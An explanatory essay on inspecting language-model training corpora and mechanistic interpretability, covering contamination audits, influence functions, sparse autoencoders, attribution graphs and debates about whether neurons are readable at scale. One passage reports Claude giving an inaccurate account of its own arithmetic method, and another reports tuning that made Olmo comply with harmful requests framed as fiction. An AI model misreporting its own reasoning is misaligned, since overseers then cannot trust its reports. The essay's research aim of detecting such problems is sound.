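"Hard" has a narrow meaning in these results. The NP-completeness result rules out a method that is quick on *every* network if P ≠ NP, which means that some problems whose answers can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. Most computer scientists believe this, but as of early December 2026 nobody had proved it. Some of the other results rest on similar unproved assumptions. Even a proof would not settle how hard it is to find circuits in the networks that training produces. Engineers routinely solve large NP-complete problems when the particular cases are favorable, and Adolfi and colleagues say that existing software for such problems might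 help with some circuit searches. They also say that trained networks may have a structure that makes the search easier, though they think the evidence so far is against it. Researchers can also look for guarantees in more limited settings, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) is about automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

### When two explanations both work

A researcher who finds a circuit and works out what its parts do may not have found the only explanation. This is the problem of identifiability, and it can arise even in a very small network.

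Suppose a network decides whether an essay needs a third marker. It has two inputs, which show whether each of two markers passed the essay, and its output should be 1 only if the markers disagree. Between the inputs and the output are four units, each of which is either 1 or 0:

- P is 1 if at least one marker passed the essay.
- Q is 1 if both did.
- R is 1 if only the first marker did.
- S is 1 if only the second marker did.

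The output is 1 when P − Q + R + S is at least 1. If you delete R and S, the network still gets all four possible cases right, because P − Q is 1 exactly when the markers disagree. If you delete P and Q instead, it also gets them all right, because R + S is 1 in the same cases. One researcher could report that the network counts passes, and another that it keeps track of who gave them.

More essays can't settle this, because the two circuits in this network agree on every possible input. More essays would help if a unit responded to essays that contained both a counterargument and the word "however", since new essays with only one of the two would show which mattered. Examining all the units does settle it, since both circuits are there and the network adds up their results. That is easy with four units, because there are only 16 subsets to test. Six of them reproduce the right answers. Nobody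 can test every subset in a large network, and Adolfi and colleagues' result on counting circuits means there is probably no quick general way to find out how many rivals an explanation has.

So a match between a circuit and the model's answers can't establish that the circuit is the only explanation. The explanation may still be good enough for some purposes. Both researchers would correctly predict which essays go to a third marker. But if the first one switched off P and Q to stop this from happening, R and S would still send the essays there. The same could happen to a developer who removed a circuit that lowered the marks of dialect essays. The developer would have to have the model mark new dialect essays to check whether the repair had worked.

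## What inspection of the training text has found

A training corpus is ordinary text, so anyone can read it if the developer allows it. When Bender and colleagues described documentation debt in 2021, few people had done so. Developers usually explained how they had collected a corpus but published little about what was in it. Researchers have since examined many public corpora, and some can now search trillions of tokens in seconds.

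### Whose writing survives the filters

One of the first detailed studies was of C4, the corpus behind Google's T5 and Switch-C. Google had published its filtering program, but running it cost thousands of dollars. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, put a copy of the corpus online and examined its 365 million documents. The website that contributed the most text was Google's patent database. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require filings in a language other than English, so translation software may have written the English versions. In a sample of 175,000 web addresses, 51.3% led to servers in the United States. India, which has the second-largest English-speaking population, had 3.4% as many as the United States. (Server location is only a rough guide to where writers live.)

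The list of about 400 banned words removed some 30 million documents. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of these into 50 groups by vocabulary, and only 31% fell into groups that were mainly sexual. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics. The researchers also used a program trained on 60 million tweets to guess the documents' dialects. By its estimates, the list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but 6.2% in white-aligned English.

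African American English made up just 0.07% of the text left after filtering. The word list explains only part of this, since restoring the documents it removed would raise the share to about 0.11%. People may seldom write in the dialect on the pages the crawler reached, or the program used to detect it, which was trained on tweets, may fail to recognise it in longer prose. Either way, an exam board using a marking model trained on C4 would have good reason to test it on essays written in the dialect.

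Text in less widely used languages had more basic problems. For *Quality at a Glance* (2021), Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues recruited 51 volunteers to check random samples of up to 100 lines from each of 205 language-specific corpora in five public collections, three of which pair sentences with their translations. Fifteen samples didn't contain one correct sentence. Some held text in the wrong language, and others held no language at all. Averages can hide these problems. In mC4, a multilingual relative of C4, 93% of sentences were acceptable when larger languages counted for more, but only 72% when every language counted equally.

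### Sampling, searching and counting

The volunteers read no more than about 0.002% of the sentences in any of the five collections, which was enough because the faults were so common. If a share *p* of documents has some feature, the chance that *n* randomly chosen documents all lack it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−*pn*). This falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3, so a reader needs about 3/*p* documents for a 95% chance of finding at least one example. By the same rule, if 100 random lines contain no correct sentence, the true share of correct sentences is probably below 3%.

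Someone reading documents at random needs to read about three million to have a 95% chance of finding something that occurs in one document in a million, however large the corpus is. *FLUX* (2026) describes a corpus of about 60 billion tokens. Its developers compared 62 million documents with the questions in several standard tests and found matches in 243, or 3.9 per million. Someone reading at random would need about 765,000 documents for the same chance of finding one match, which would take nearly a year and a half without sleep at a minute each. A program could find all the exact matches because it had the questions to compare with.

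An examining body could look for its past papers in the same way, by searching for a distinctive sentence from each. This wouldn't work for essays written in dialect, because no single phrase appears in all of them. To find those, it would have to read a sample of the text or use a classifier, which would make some errors.

Sampling also fails when readers can't recognise what they are looking for. The patents in C4 came from a site known to use translation software, but a web page written by a chatbot usually has no such clue. *SynthSentry* (2026), which proposes a way to score a corpus for machine-written text, assumes that inspection won't catch such text and that any large crawl now contains an unknown amount of it.

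Counting can reveal things that nobody thought to search for. For *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) ran programs over every document in ten corpora, more than 35 terabytes in all, and tallied document lengths, web addresses and repeated passages. Nearly 1% of the documents in the Pile, an open corpus from 2020, were exactly 8,194 characters long. They were mathematics exercises that someone had cut to that length. About half the documents in RedPajama, an open imitation of the corpus behind Meta's first Llama model, were duplicates. The team, at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), also ran such counts on its own new corpus and found a bug in the program that removed duplicates.

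To measure personal data, Elazar and colleagues counted strings that looked like email addresses, phone numbers or internet addresses. They estimated that the English part of mC4 contained 201 million email addresses and 4 billion phone numbers. When they checked 100 matches of each kind by hand, 92 of the email addresses were genuine but only 66 of the phone numbers. In a collection of image captions, only 7 of 100 apparent phone numbers were real. Researchers who count strings across a whole corpus therefore still need to check a sample to know what they have counted.

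### Test questions in the corpus

If a training corpus contains a test's questions, a model's good score may reflect memory rather than skill. Dodge and colleagues found 15% of the reference summaries from one news summarisation test word for word in C4. Elazar and colleagues checked 82 test sets against four corpora. For 15 of the sets, 5% or more of the examples appeared in at least one corpus. RedPajama contained every example from COPA, a test of reasoning about causes.

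Recent audits report much lower figures. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) examined web pages that language models had rewritten. In the worst case, 5,991 of about 10.5 million documents, or 0.057%, shared a run of ten words with a test question. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) checked 303,139 questions from twelve tests against samples of four corpora. In nine of the tests, under 0.3% of the questions had matches.

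Both figures can understate how much test material a corpus contains. The first is a share of documents, and one document can hold a whole exam. In *FLUX*, 117 documents contained 322 matches with MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, though the developers removed them before training. The second comes from samples of at most a million documents per corpus, and a question that appears once in a billion documents has at most a one in a thousand chance of turning up in such a sample. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* partly makes up for this by also filtering the training text and scoring the models again without the questions it had matched. All these audits look for shared wording, so they can miss translated or rephrased questions.

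### How to search a whole corpus

The most common kind of search index lists the documents that contain each word, much as the index at the back of a book lists pages. A search for "essay" and "dialect" then only has to compare two lists. In *GAIA Search*, Piktus, Ogundepo and colleagues (2023) built indexes of this kind for four public collections with 3.4 billion documents between them. The indexes took up 5.55 terabytes, more than the 3.76 terabytes of text they covered.

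A suffix array is better for finding exact phrases. The program lists every position in the corpus and sorts the positions alphabetically by the text that begins there, so all the places where "the essay ignores" begins are next to one another. To find them, the program looks at the middle of the list, works out which half the phrase belongs in, and repeats the search in that half. With 4.6 trillion positions, it needs only about 43 steps.

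OLMoTrace uses a suffix array to match a model's answer against everything the model trained on. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built it for Ai2's OLMo models, the largest of which had trained on 3.2 billion documents. It works in five steps:

1. From each token in the answer, find the longest stretch that also appears word for word in the corpus. The program looks up the whole remainder of the answer. That remainder is almost never in the corpus, but the entries on either side of where it would belong show how much of it is.
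2. Discard stretches that lie inside longer ones, and keep those made of the rarest tokens. A typical answer of 458 tokens keeps about 23.
3. Fetch up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. Merge overlapping stretches, and merge results from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how much of their vocabulary they share with the question and answer.

OLMoTrace searches a model's training data for exact matches with its output, and the step that takes the most computation runs in about 4.5 seconds on average. In one case, it found that a line of calculation in a model's correct solution to a competition problem also appeared word for word in the model's later training data. The model may therefore have reproduced that line rather than worked it out.

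The results are often less helpful. A human expert gave the top document from an early version of the ranking an average relevance score of 1.90 on a scale from 0 to 3. *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM* (Willison, 2025) describes a test in which the programmer Simon Willison asked a newer model, Olmo 3, for a short biography of himself. The model wrongly said that he worked at Anthropic, and OLMoTrace returned documents that had nothing to do with him and only shared stock phrases with the answer, such as "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in".

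Small changes of wording also defeat a search for matching text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested this kind of search on code with renamed variables. Each new name broke a match into shorter pieces that many other documents also contained, so the true source no longer ranked first.

Even a good match with the training text doesn't explain a model's judgement. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced an OLMo model's answers to moral questions and found that 86% of the matching text was in the model's intermediate reasoning and only about 1% in its decision. Decisions are short, which may explain part of the gap. The problem would be worse for the student whose essay got 4 out of 6, since the character "4" appears in an enormous number of documents. Liu and colleagues warn that users shouldn't treat the documents OLMoTrace returns as causes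 of an answer, or even as evidence for it.

### Estimating what a document changed

A document influenced an answer if the answer would have been different without it. The direct test is to remove the document, train the model again and compare the answers. Nobody can afford to do this often with the largest models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that training a 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days on 1,024 processors, which would cost about $2.75 million to rent. The model's training corpus has more than a billion documents.

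Influence functions estimate, without retraining, how a model would change if a training example were removed. For example, a model with one parameter might predict the same mark for every essay. Trained on the marks 2, 4, 4 and 6, it would predict their average, 4. Retrained without the 6, it would predict 3.33, a fall of 0.67. An influence function instead uses the finished model's prediction of 4. The 6 is 2 points above that prediction and is one of four examples, so the estimated fall is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5. With thousands of examples, the estimate for this model would be almost exact.

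For a neural network, the estimated change in the error on an answer *q* after removing one document *z* from *n* is

(1/*n*) ∇L(*q*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*).

As in training, ∇L is the direction in which an error rises fastest. If the directions for the answer and the document are similar, training on the document probably helped the model produce the answer. H is a table of how the slope of the error for each parameter changes as any other parameter moves. For 32 billion parameters it would have about 10²¹ entries, so researchers must approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has settled at a point where the error is lowest, which is rarely true of large models.

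Researchers therefore need a way to check these estimates. *TRAK* (2023) used a test in which a language model trains further on a set of abstracts and then answers questions it had previously got wrong. Since the new facts must have come from the abstracts, researchers can see whether a method points to the right abstracts. Comparing an estimate with real retraining also takes less compute with small models. On 30 November 2026, Ai2 released five small models, with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, along with their training code, according to its announcement, *Introducing Olmicro*.

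In one of two recent projects that traced Olmo 3's behaviour to its training data, Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty at Georgia Tech studied which writing supports a model's ability to reason about people. They sampled 5.68 million of the corpus's 1.26 billion documents, used influence functions to estimate each one's effect on four tests, and added up the results by category. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) reports that answers to questions about social situations relied unusually heavily on literature, customer support and other writing full of dialogue. When the pair had the model "unlearn" the most influential documents in the literature category, its score on those questions fell further than when it unlearned random literature. This is better evidence of a cause than a matching phrase in the training data, though unlearning only approximates training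 without those documents. The result also supports a claim about a kind of writing more than about any single document.

The company Goodfire studied a much smaller set of data, the examples of better and worse answers that developers use late in training. This stage had made Olmo more likely to comply with harmful requests, for example when someone presented them as fiction. Ai2 reports that Goodfire traced part of the change to examples in which the preferred answer complied and the rejected one didn't, and then tested targeted fixes. Goodfire's method predicts from such examples what training will strengthen or suppress. It also revealed that the model had become more likely to write one very odd kind of fan fiction, which nobody had thought to test for. Both accounts come from Ai2, which has an interest in showing that open data is useful, but other researchers can repeat the work because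 the data is public.

### Corpora built to be documented

Bender and colleagues proposed that developers collect only as much text as they can document. If documentation and scale conflict, models built on documented corpora should be noticeably worse. Olmo 3 is one test of this. Its corpus, Dolma 3, began as a pool of 9 trillion tokens, from which Ai2 chose a mix of about 6 trillion for the main stage of training. Ai2 published the pool, the mix, the programs that made them, and copies of the model saved at different stages. The table compares a later version of the 32-billion-parameter model with Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model of the same size trained on about six times as many tokens. The scores come from Ettinger and colleagues.

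| Test | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 78.1 | 70.9 |
| Following precise instructions (IFBench) | 68.1 | 37.3 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 86.4 | 88.8 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench v3) | 83.3 | 90.2 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 57.5 | 67.3 |

Publishing the corpus clearly didn't rule out good performance at this size. But Dolma 3's mix is only about an eighth as large as MiMo-V2.5's corpus, and Olmo 3 has about a ninetieth as many parameters as Kimi K3. Dolma 3 is also "documented" only in a limited sense. Anyone can download the text, search it and see where it came from, and software has sorted it into 576 categories, but nobody has read more than a small fraction of it. It therefore fits the source-by-source version of the 2021 proposal but would fail any version that required people to read everything.

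Other researchers can also build on Dolma 3. *SwaFlow* (2026) trained a different kind of language model on its mix and released the order of the data and 386 saved states. If a behaviour appears between two of those states, researchers can regenerate the text the model was trained on in that interval.

The Common Pile is a stricter test because it contains only text that is in the public domain or that its owners have licensed for anyone to use. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, gathered eight terabytes from 30 sources, including court decisions, research papers and old books. The team did much of the work by hand. A web page can carry an open licence that covers only one of its images, so the team checked the thousand largest web domains and kept those where the licence covered everything. People also repost copyrighted work under false licences, so the team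 left out whole sources whose licence records it didn't trust.

The team then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. It beat models of similar size and training budget on more than half the tests, and was especially good at programming. It did worse on common sense, possibly because the corpus has few personal blogs or pages about hobbies and sports. Restricting a corpus to text with clear permissions therefore changes whose writing it includes, much as a word filter does.

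Kandpal and colleagues also struggled to scale up because the supply of openly licensed text they could verify was limited. For a second model, trained on two trillion tokens, they had to repeat some sources up to 16 times. Qwen3 8B, trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better on most tests. Ai2 avoided this limit by using ordinary web pages, most of which are still under copyright. Anyone who publishes such a corpus risks copyright complaints, which have already forced people to take down copies of the Pile.

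So the 2021 argument was too pessimistic about what people can learn from a corpus of several trillion tokens. The tools for counting and searching would presumably work on larger corpora too, given enough storage. A developer that keeps its corpus private could run them itself, but outsiders can't because they don't have access to the text.

People without access to a model's training text can only test the finished model for signs that it has seen a particular text. *Uncovering the Tells* (2026) tests methods of this kind on eleven models with between 125 million and 14 billion parameters, chosen because they were trained on public corpora, the Pile and Dolma, so the right answers are known. An exam board could use such a method to test whether a closed model used for marking had been trained on past papers, but it could not verify a negative result without the developer's help.

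## What taking models apart has found, and whether size makes it harder

Even without the training text, anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model, record every number inside it, and change any of those numbers to see what happens. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability use these methods to try to work out how a model produces its answers.

Researchers who take models apart mostly study attention heads and neurons. Both are found in the layers of transformers, the type of network used in nearly all of today's large language models. Attention heads move information between tokens, so that the model can connect "she" in an essay with the person it refers to. Each neuron works on one token at a time, combining the numbers that reach it into a single number, its activation. Researchers say a neuron "fires" when its activation is strong.

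### Why single neurons are hard to read

Many neurons respond to mixtures of inputs that seem unrelated, which makes a model harder to take apart than if each neuron stood for one thing. Anthropic (2023) gave this as the reason its researchers had given up hope of finding one meaning per neuron. The standard example is a neuron in Inception v1, an early image-recognition network, that fires for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models were also hard to explain. According to the forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the 307,000 neurons in a version of GPT-2, but these captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%.

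The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network can store more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own pattern across many neurons. Suppose a network with two neurons has to keep track of whether a text is about chess, cooking or law. It can represent them like this:

- chess as (1, 0)
- cooking as (−0.5, 0.87)
- law as (−0.5, −0.87)

A text about chess sets the two neurons to 1 and 0. A later layer measures how much of a feature is present by multiplying the neurons' values by that feature's two numbers and adding the results. This gives 1 for chess and −0.5 for each of the other two features, so if negative results count as zero, only chess is left. A text about both chess and cooking sets the neurons to 0.5 and 0.87, which gives about 0.5 for each of those features. If all three subjects are present, their patterns cancel out and the information is lost.

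The scheme works as long as most features are absent most of the time, and most subjects are absent from most texts. But it makes the neurons hard to interpret. The first neuron responds to all three subjects, so someone who studied it alone would find no sensible description of what it does.

### Turning activity into features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo this packing. It takes a list of activations, *x*, and rewrites it as a much longer list of feature strengths, *h*, nearly all of them zero. It then rebuilds the activations by adding up the features' directions, each multiplied by its strength: x̂ = Σ *hᵢdᵢ*. Training makes the following total as small as possible:

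‖*x* − x̂‖² + λ Σ|*hᵢ*|

The first part measures how far the rebuilt activations are from the real ones. The second penalises the use of features, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Ideally the penalty would depend on the number of active features, but a count changes in jumps and training works by small steps, so researchers often penalise the features' total strength instead. In another version, they keep a fixed number of the strongest features and set the rest to zero.

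Suppose two neurons have the values 3 and 4, λ is 0.1, and the autoencoder can use the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the values exactly by using the first two directions at strengths 3 and 4, for a penalty of 0.7. Using the third direction alone, at strength 5, is also exact and has a penalty of only 0.5, so training favours the single feature. A strength of 4.95 is slightly better, because it adds 0.0025 to the error but takes 0.005 off the penalty. The autoencoder therefore tends to underestimate the strength of the features it finds. It also misses faint ones. It would leave out a second feature at right angles to the first with a strength of 0.04, because doing so adds 0.0016 to the error, while including the feature would add 0.004 to the penalty.

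In *Methodological disaster zone*, a set of notes to a rap song about quarrels in the field, Potts (2026) calls this an inherent tension. The harder researchers push for few active features, the easier the features are to interpret and the less faithful they are to the model. The features also aren't unique. If the autoencoder in the example had two copies of the direction (0.6, 0.8), using each at strength 2.5 would give the same total as using one at strength 5. One autoencoder may therefore find a single feature where another finds two, and the total can't be used to choose between them.

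Anthropic first tried the method on a language model with a single layer. In 2024 it reported in its online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, that the method also worked on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The largest autoencoder could hold about 34 million features, some of which matched recognisable things such as famous places or errors in computer code. The researchers could also test a feature by changing its strength. When they turned up the features for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude mentioned the bridge or something related in all its answers. This is much better evidence of what a feature does than a list of texts on which it is active.

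The list of features was far from complete. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) notes that replacing the activations at one layer of a language model with an autoencoder's version of them usually makes the model much worse at predicting text. It then performs about as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Tracing a process through several layers would require several such replacements.

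Autoencoders are also expensive. Potts estimates that retraining Gemma Scope, a large public set of autoencoders for Google's Gemma models, would cost more than $200,000 in computing time, excluding the cost of running the Gemma models to collect their activations. For an examining body that already knows what it is looking for, such as signs that a model has recognised dialect, it would be far cheaper to train a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's activations.

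### From features to circuits

A probe can show that information about dialect is present in the model, but not that the model uses it when choosing a mark. To test whether it does, researchers switch off parts of the model and measure how much worse it does. A common test uses sentences such as "When Mary and John met at the library, John handed a book to", where the next word should be "Mary". Researchers subtract the model's score for "John" from its score for "Mary", and see how far this difference falls when they disable one attention head.

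Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, ran this test on Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 7 billion parameters. Disabling the most important head cut the average difference by 90%, from 0.79 to 0.08. In the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the difference fell from 1.37 to −1.03, so the model now preferred the wrong name. Disabling a randomly chosen head from the middle of the network did no damage. This check is important because if removing any part ruined the answer, the test couldn't show which parts matter.

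Activation patching is a gentler method. A researcher could run a model that marks essays on one essay that answers an objection and on a copy without the paragraph containing the answer, then copy the activity of one part of the model from the first run into the second. If the mark goes up, that part carries information about the objection. Naseem (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, calls this the gold standard for showing that a part has an effect, but notes that it takes a lot of computation. Automated searches are faster, though they may miss circuits spread over many parts.

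Attribution graphs combine features with circuits to trace how a model produces a single answer. Researchers first train a substitute for the model's neurons, made of sparse features that approximate what each layer computes. They run one prompt through it and calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. Then they remove the weak contributions and draw the rest as a diagram of arrows. To check the diagram, they strengthen or suppress some of the features in the original model.

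Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then features that led to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, it answered "Sacramento". The model therefore used an intermediate step, which a correct answer alone couldn't have shown.

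Another of their examples is relevant to a student who asks a model to explain a mark. To add 36 and 59, Claude used one set of features to estimate the sum and another to work out its last digit. But when the researchers asked how it had found the answer, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. Claude's answer was right, and the method it described was valid, but it wasn't the method Claude had used.

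Lindsey and colleagues said their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even those graphs describe the substitute, which doesn't match the model perfectly, and they don't explain why each attention head draws on particular earlier tokens. At the time, a person needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words. An essay has several hundred words, and the examining body has thousands of essays.

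### Whether neurons were readable all along

All this work assumes that neurons are too tangled to read directly. Nick Cammarata, one of the first people to argue this, withdrew the claim in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata wrote that much of the early evidence for superposition was a mistake. Cammarata had helped collect some of that evidence in 2019 and now works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models. On the new account, the neuron that fires for both cats and cars responds to a V shape that appears in both.

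Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to do several unrelated things began by detecting one thing and branched into related ones during training. One neuron in a language model at first detected the letters "iy". Later in training it also fired for "diy", and then for "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it detected two unrelated things.

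Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and only 2–4% remain unexplained. These figures count a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Cammarata found similar results in models as large as Kimi K3. In 2023, researchers on a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons. Cammarata credits better tools and newer model designs for the difference, but calls the new figures preliminary, partly because they depend on how much weak activity a researcher ignores and on what counts as one job.

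In a companion paper from Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more formally on a single model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's expert layers for every token, its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied. Using these descriptions, another model could distinguish a passage that made the neuron fire from a random one with 95% accuracy. Random passages are easy to rule out, so a harder test was to predict the neuron's activity token by token. Replacing a neuron's strong activity with these predictions recovered 73% of the performance that could be restored. The researchers accept that some neurons have several unrelated jobs.

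These are good results, but a 2.9% rise in error may matter more than it seems. Bushnaq's warning about autoencoders applies here too, because the last small improvements in a model's predictions take a great deal of computation. The model's design may also explain some of the tidiness. The model is a mixture of experts, in which a component called a router selects which neurons process each token. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group that posts as inneratom-ai (2026) checked two other models of this type and found that their neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens the router had sent them. When the group sorted the same tokens with an ordinary clustering program, the neurons looked almost as selective. The group has not yet repeated this check on the model Goodfire used.

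Other researchers were divided over Cammarata's essay. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, reports that one called it the most important AI paper of the year, while Potts thought it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture much. Goodfire also has money at stake. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI had talked with the company about acquiring it or forming a partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

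Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% probably measure different things, so they need not conflict. A researcher might have a good description of every neuron in a marking model, including one that fires for "however" and one that fires for spelling mistakes, without knowing how hundreds of thousands of them together produce a mark of 4. Cammarata acknowledges that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

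### Whether size makes it harder

If superposition were mainly a response to a shortage of neurons, larger models might be easier to understand because they have more neurons. Cammarata reports something close to this for image networks. Across versions of an improved Inception that differed 300-fold in size, neurons were understandable at every size but more specialised in the larger versions. A small network might have one neuron for cars, while a large one has separate neurons for many kinds of car. Each neuron is then no harder to understand, but there are many more of them to study.

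The group inneratom-ai measured how many neurons a language model needs for each token, using 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It kept only the most active neurons and looked for the smallest share that held the rise in error to 2.9%, the figure Goodfire had reported. Within each of the four families of ordinary models, in which every token passes through the whole network, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total.

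| Family | Sizes compared | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 100-fold | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 23-fold | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 7-fold | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 4-fold | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

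In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. At ten seconds per neuron description, it would take about 39 hours to read through what the smallest Gemma used for a single token, and 33 days for the largest. By this measure, understanding everything a model does gets harder with size, though more slowly than the model grows. The result comes from a forum post by a little-known group, and other researchers have yet to confirm it. It also covers everything that goes into a prediction, and a researcher who only wants to know whether length affects a mark may need to find far fewer neurons.

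Venkatesh looked at specific abilities instead and reached a more hopeful conclusion. The study covers three models from Pythia, a family of open models that researchers often use for experiments, and three from Qwen2.5, an older relative of Qwen3. Venkatesh disabled attention heads one after another, starting with the most important, and counted how many it took to do 80% of the possible damage. The tasks were the Mary and John task, copying a pattern from earlier in a random sequence, and recalling facts that every model in the family knew, such as the capital of France.

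| Model | Parameters | Heads for names | Heads for copying | Heads for shared facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 160 million | 5 | could not do the task | 135 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia | 6.9 billion | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The differences between families are much larger than those between sizes. Venkatesh attributes them to how the heads work. Each head in Pythia has its own way of labelling earlier tokens and its own record of what they contain. In Qwen2.5, groups of six or seven heads share these, which saves memory. Most leading models now use some form of sharing, and Venkatesh suggests that these models may be easier to study than people think.

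The comparison has several weaknesses. The two families also differ in their training text, their vocabularies and the way Venkatesh worded the questions, so something other than sharing could explain the gap. Disabling a shared component disturbs six or seven heads at once, so one step in Qwen2.5 is bigger than one in Pythia. The paper also gives two conflicting figures, one and eight, for the number of heads needed for facts in the smallest Qwen2.5.

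A single critical head may not mean a simple mechanism, either. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the critical head for both names and facts is in the first layer. Removing a head there might garble the input to every later layer, in which case the damage wouldn't show how the model handles names or facts. To find out whether this happens, Venkatesh would have to examine what the head passes on or measure how much the model's other abilities suffer.

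Within Pythia, the effect of size depends on what you measure. The smallest model lost most of its recall only after 135 of its 144 heads were removed, while the largest did so after 93 of its 1,024. When each model was tested on the facts it knew, including harder ones, the number of heads fell with size, from 135 to 36 to 4. For copying, the number rose from 22 to 28. Results from six models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, can show that difficulty doesn't always rise with size, but they can't establish what happens in a model with trillions.

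The best-known attempt on a much larger model is *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), by Tom Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They studied how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, answers multiple-choice questions. The methods developed on small models also worked on Chinchilla, and the researchers found a fairly small set of heads and layers responsible for choosing the letter of the right answer. But they could only partly explain what those heads did. The heads seemed to track an option's place in the list, such as second or third, but this explanation worked less well when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters.

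### Full understanding or useful tools

People disagree about how much understanding to hope for partly because they disagree about what it is for. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei (2025) argued that people can't meaningfully predict or rule out harmful behaviour in a model whose workings are opaque. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, set the company a goal of being able to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025) argues that this kind of goal is realistic, because biologists have learned a great deal from indirect and imperfect measurements, while researchers can observe every part of a neural network and repeat an experiment as often as their budget allows. Goodfire guessed that fewer than 150 people in the world were working on the problem full time, and conceded that success was not guaranteed.

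The doubts come largely from practical tests. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team described an attempt to detect harmful requests from a model's internal activity. Simple probes trained on the raw activations worked well, even on kinds of request that they hadn't seen in training. Probes that used only a small number of autoencoder features did worse on the new kinds. Potts and colleagues had found something similar with AxBench, a test of methods for changing a model's behaviour, in which simple methods outperformed sparse autoencoders. (Others have since replied that autoencoders can win.)

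In December 2025, Nanda and the rest of the DeepMind team said in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole models. They would instead choose specific problems on the way to safe advanced AI and measure whether their methods helped. Potts thinks the wider field adopted autoencoders on too little evidence and then dropped them just as abruptly, mistaking the limits of one tool for a reason to give up the larger effort.

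Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott went further in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), arguing that a large model is a complex system, like the weather, and that nobody should expect to reduce its parameters to an account a person can follow. They recommended working from the top down, looking for broad patterns of activity connected with concepts such as honesty, without explaining every neuron and connection. Their argument resembles Lillicrap and Kording's about Go, and it also leaves room for a short description of a single behaviour, such as how a model treats essay length.

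For most of the examining body's questions, the pragmatic approach seems good enough. If researchers suppress the signal that a probe identifies as dialect and the marks change, the body has learned something important without understanding the rest of the model. But unchanged marks would show only that this particular signal had no effect. The body could promise that dialect will never lower a student's marks only if it knew every way that could happen, and no method so far can provide that knowledge for a large model.

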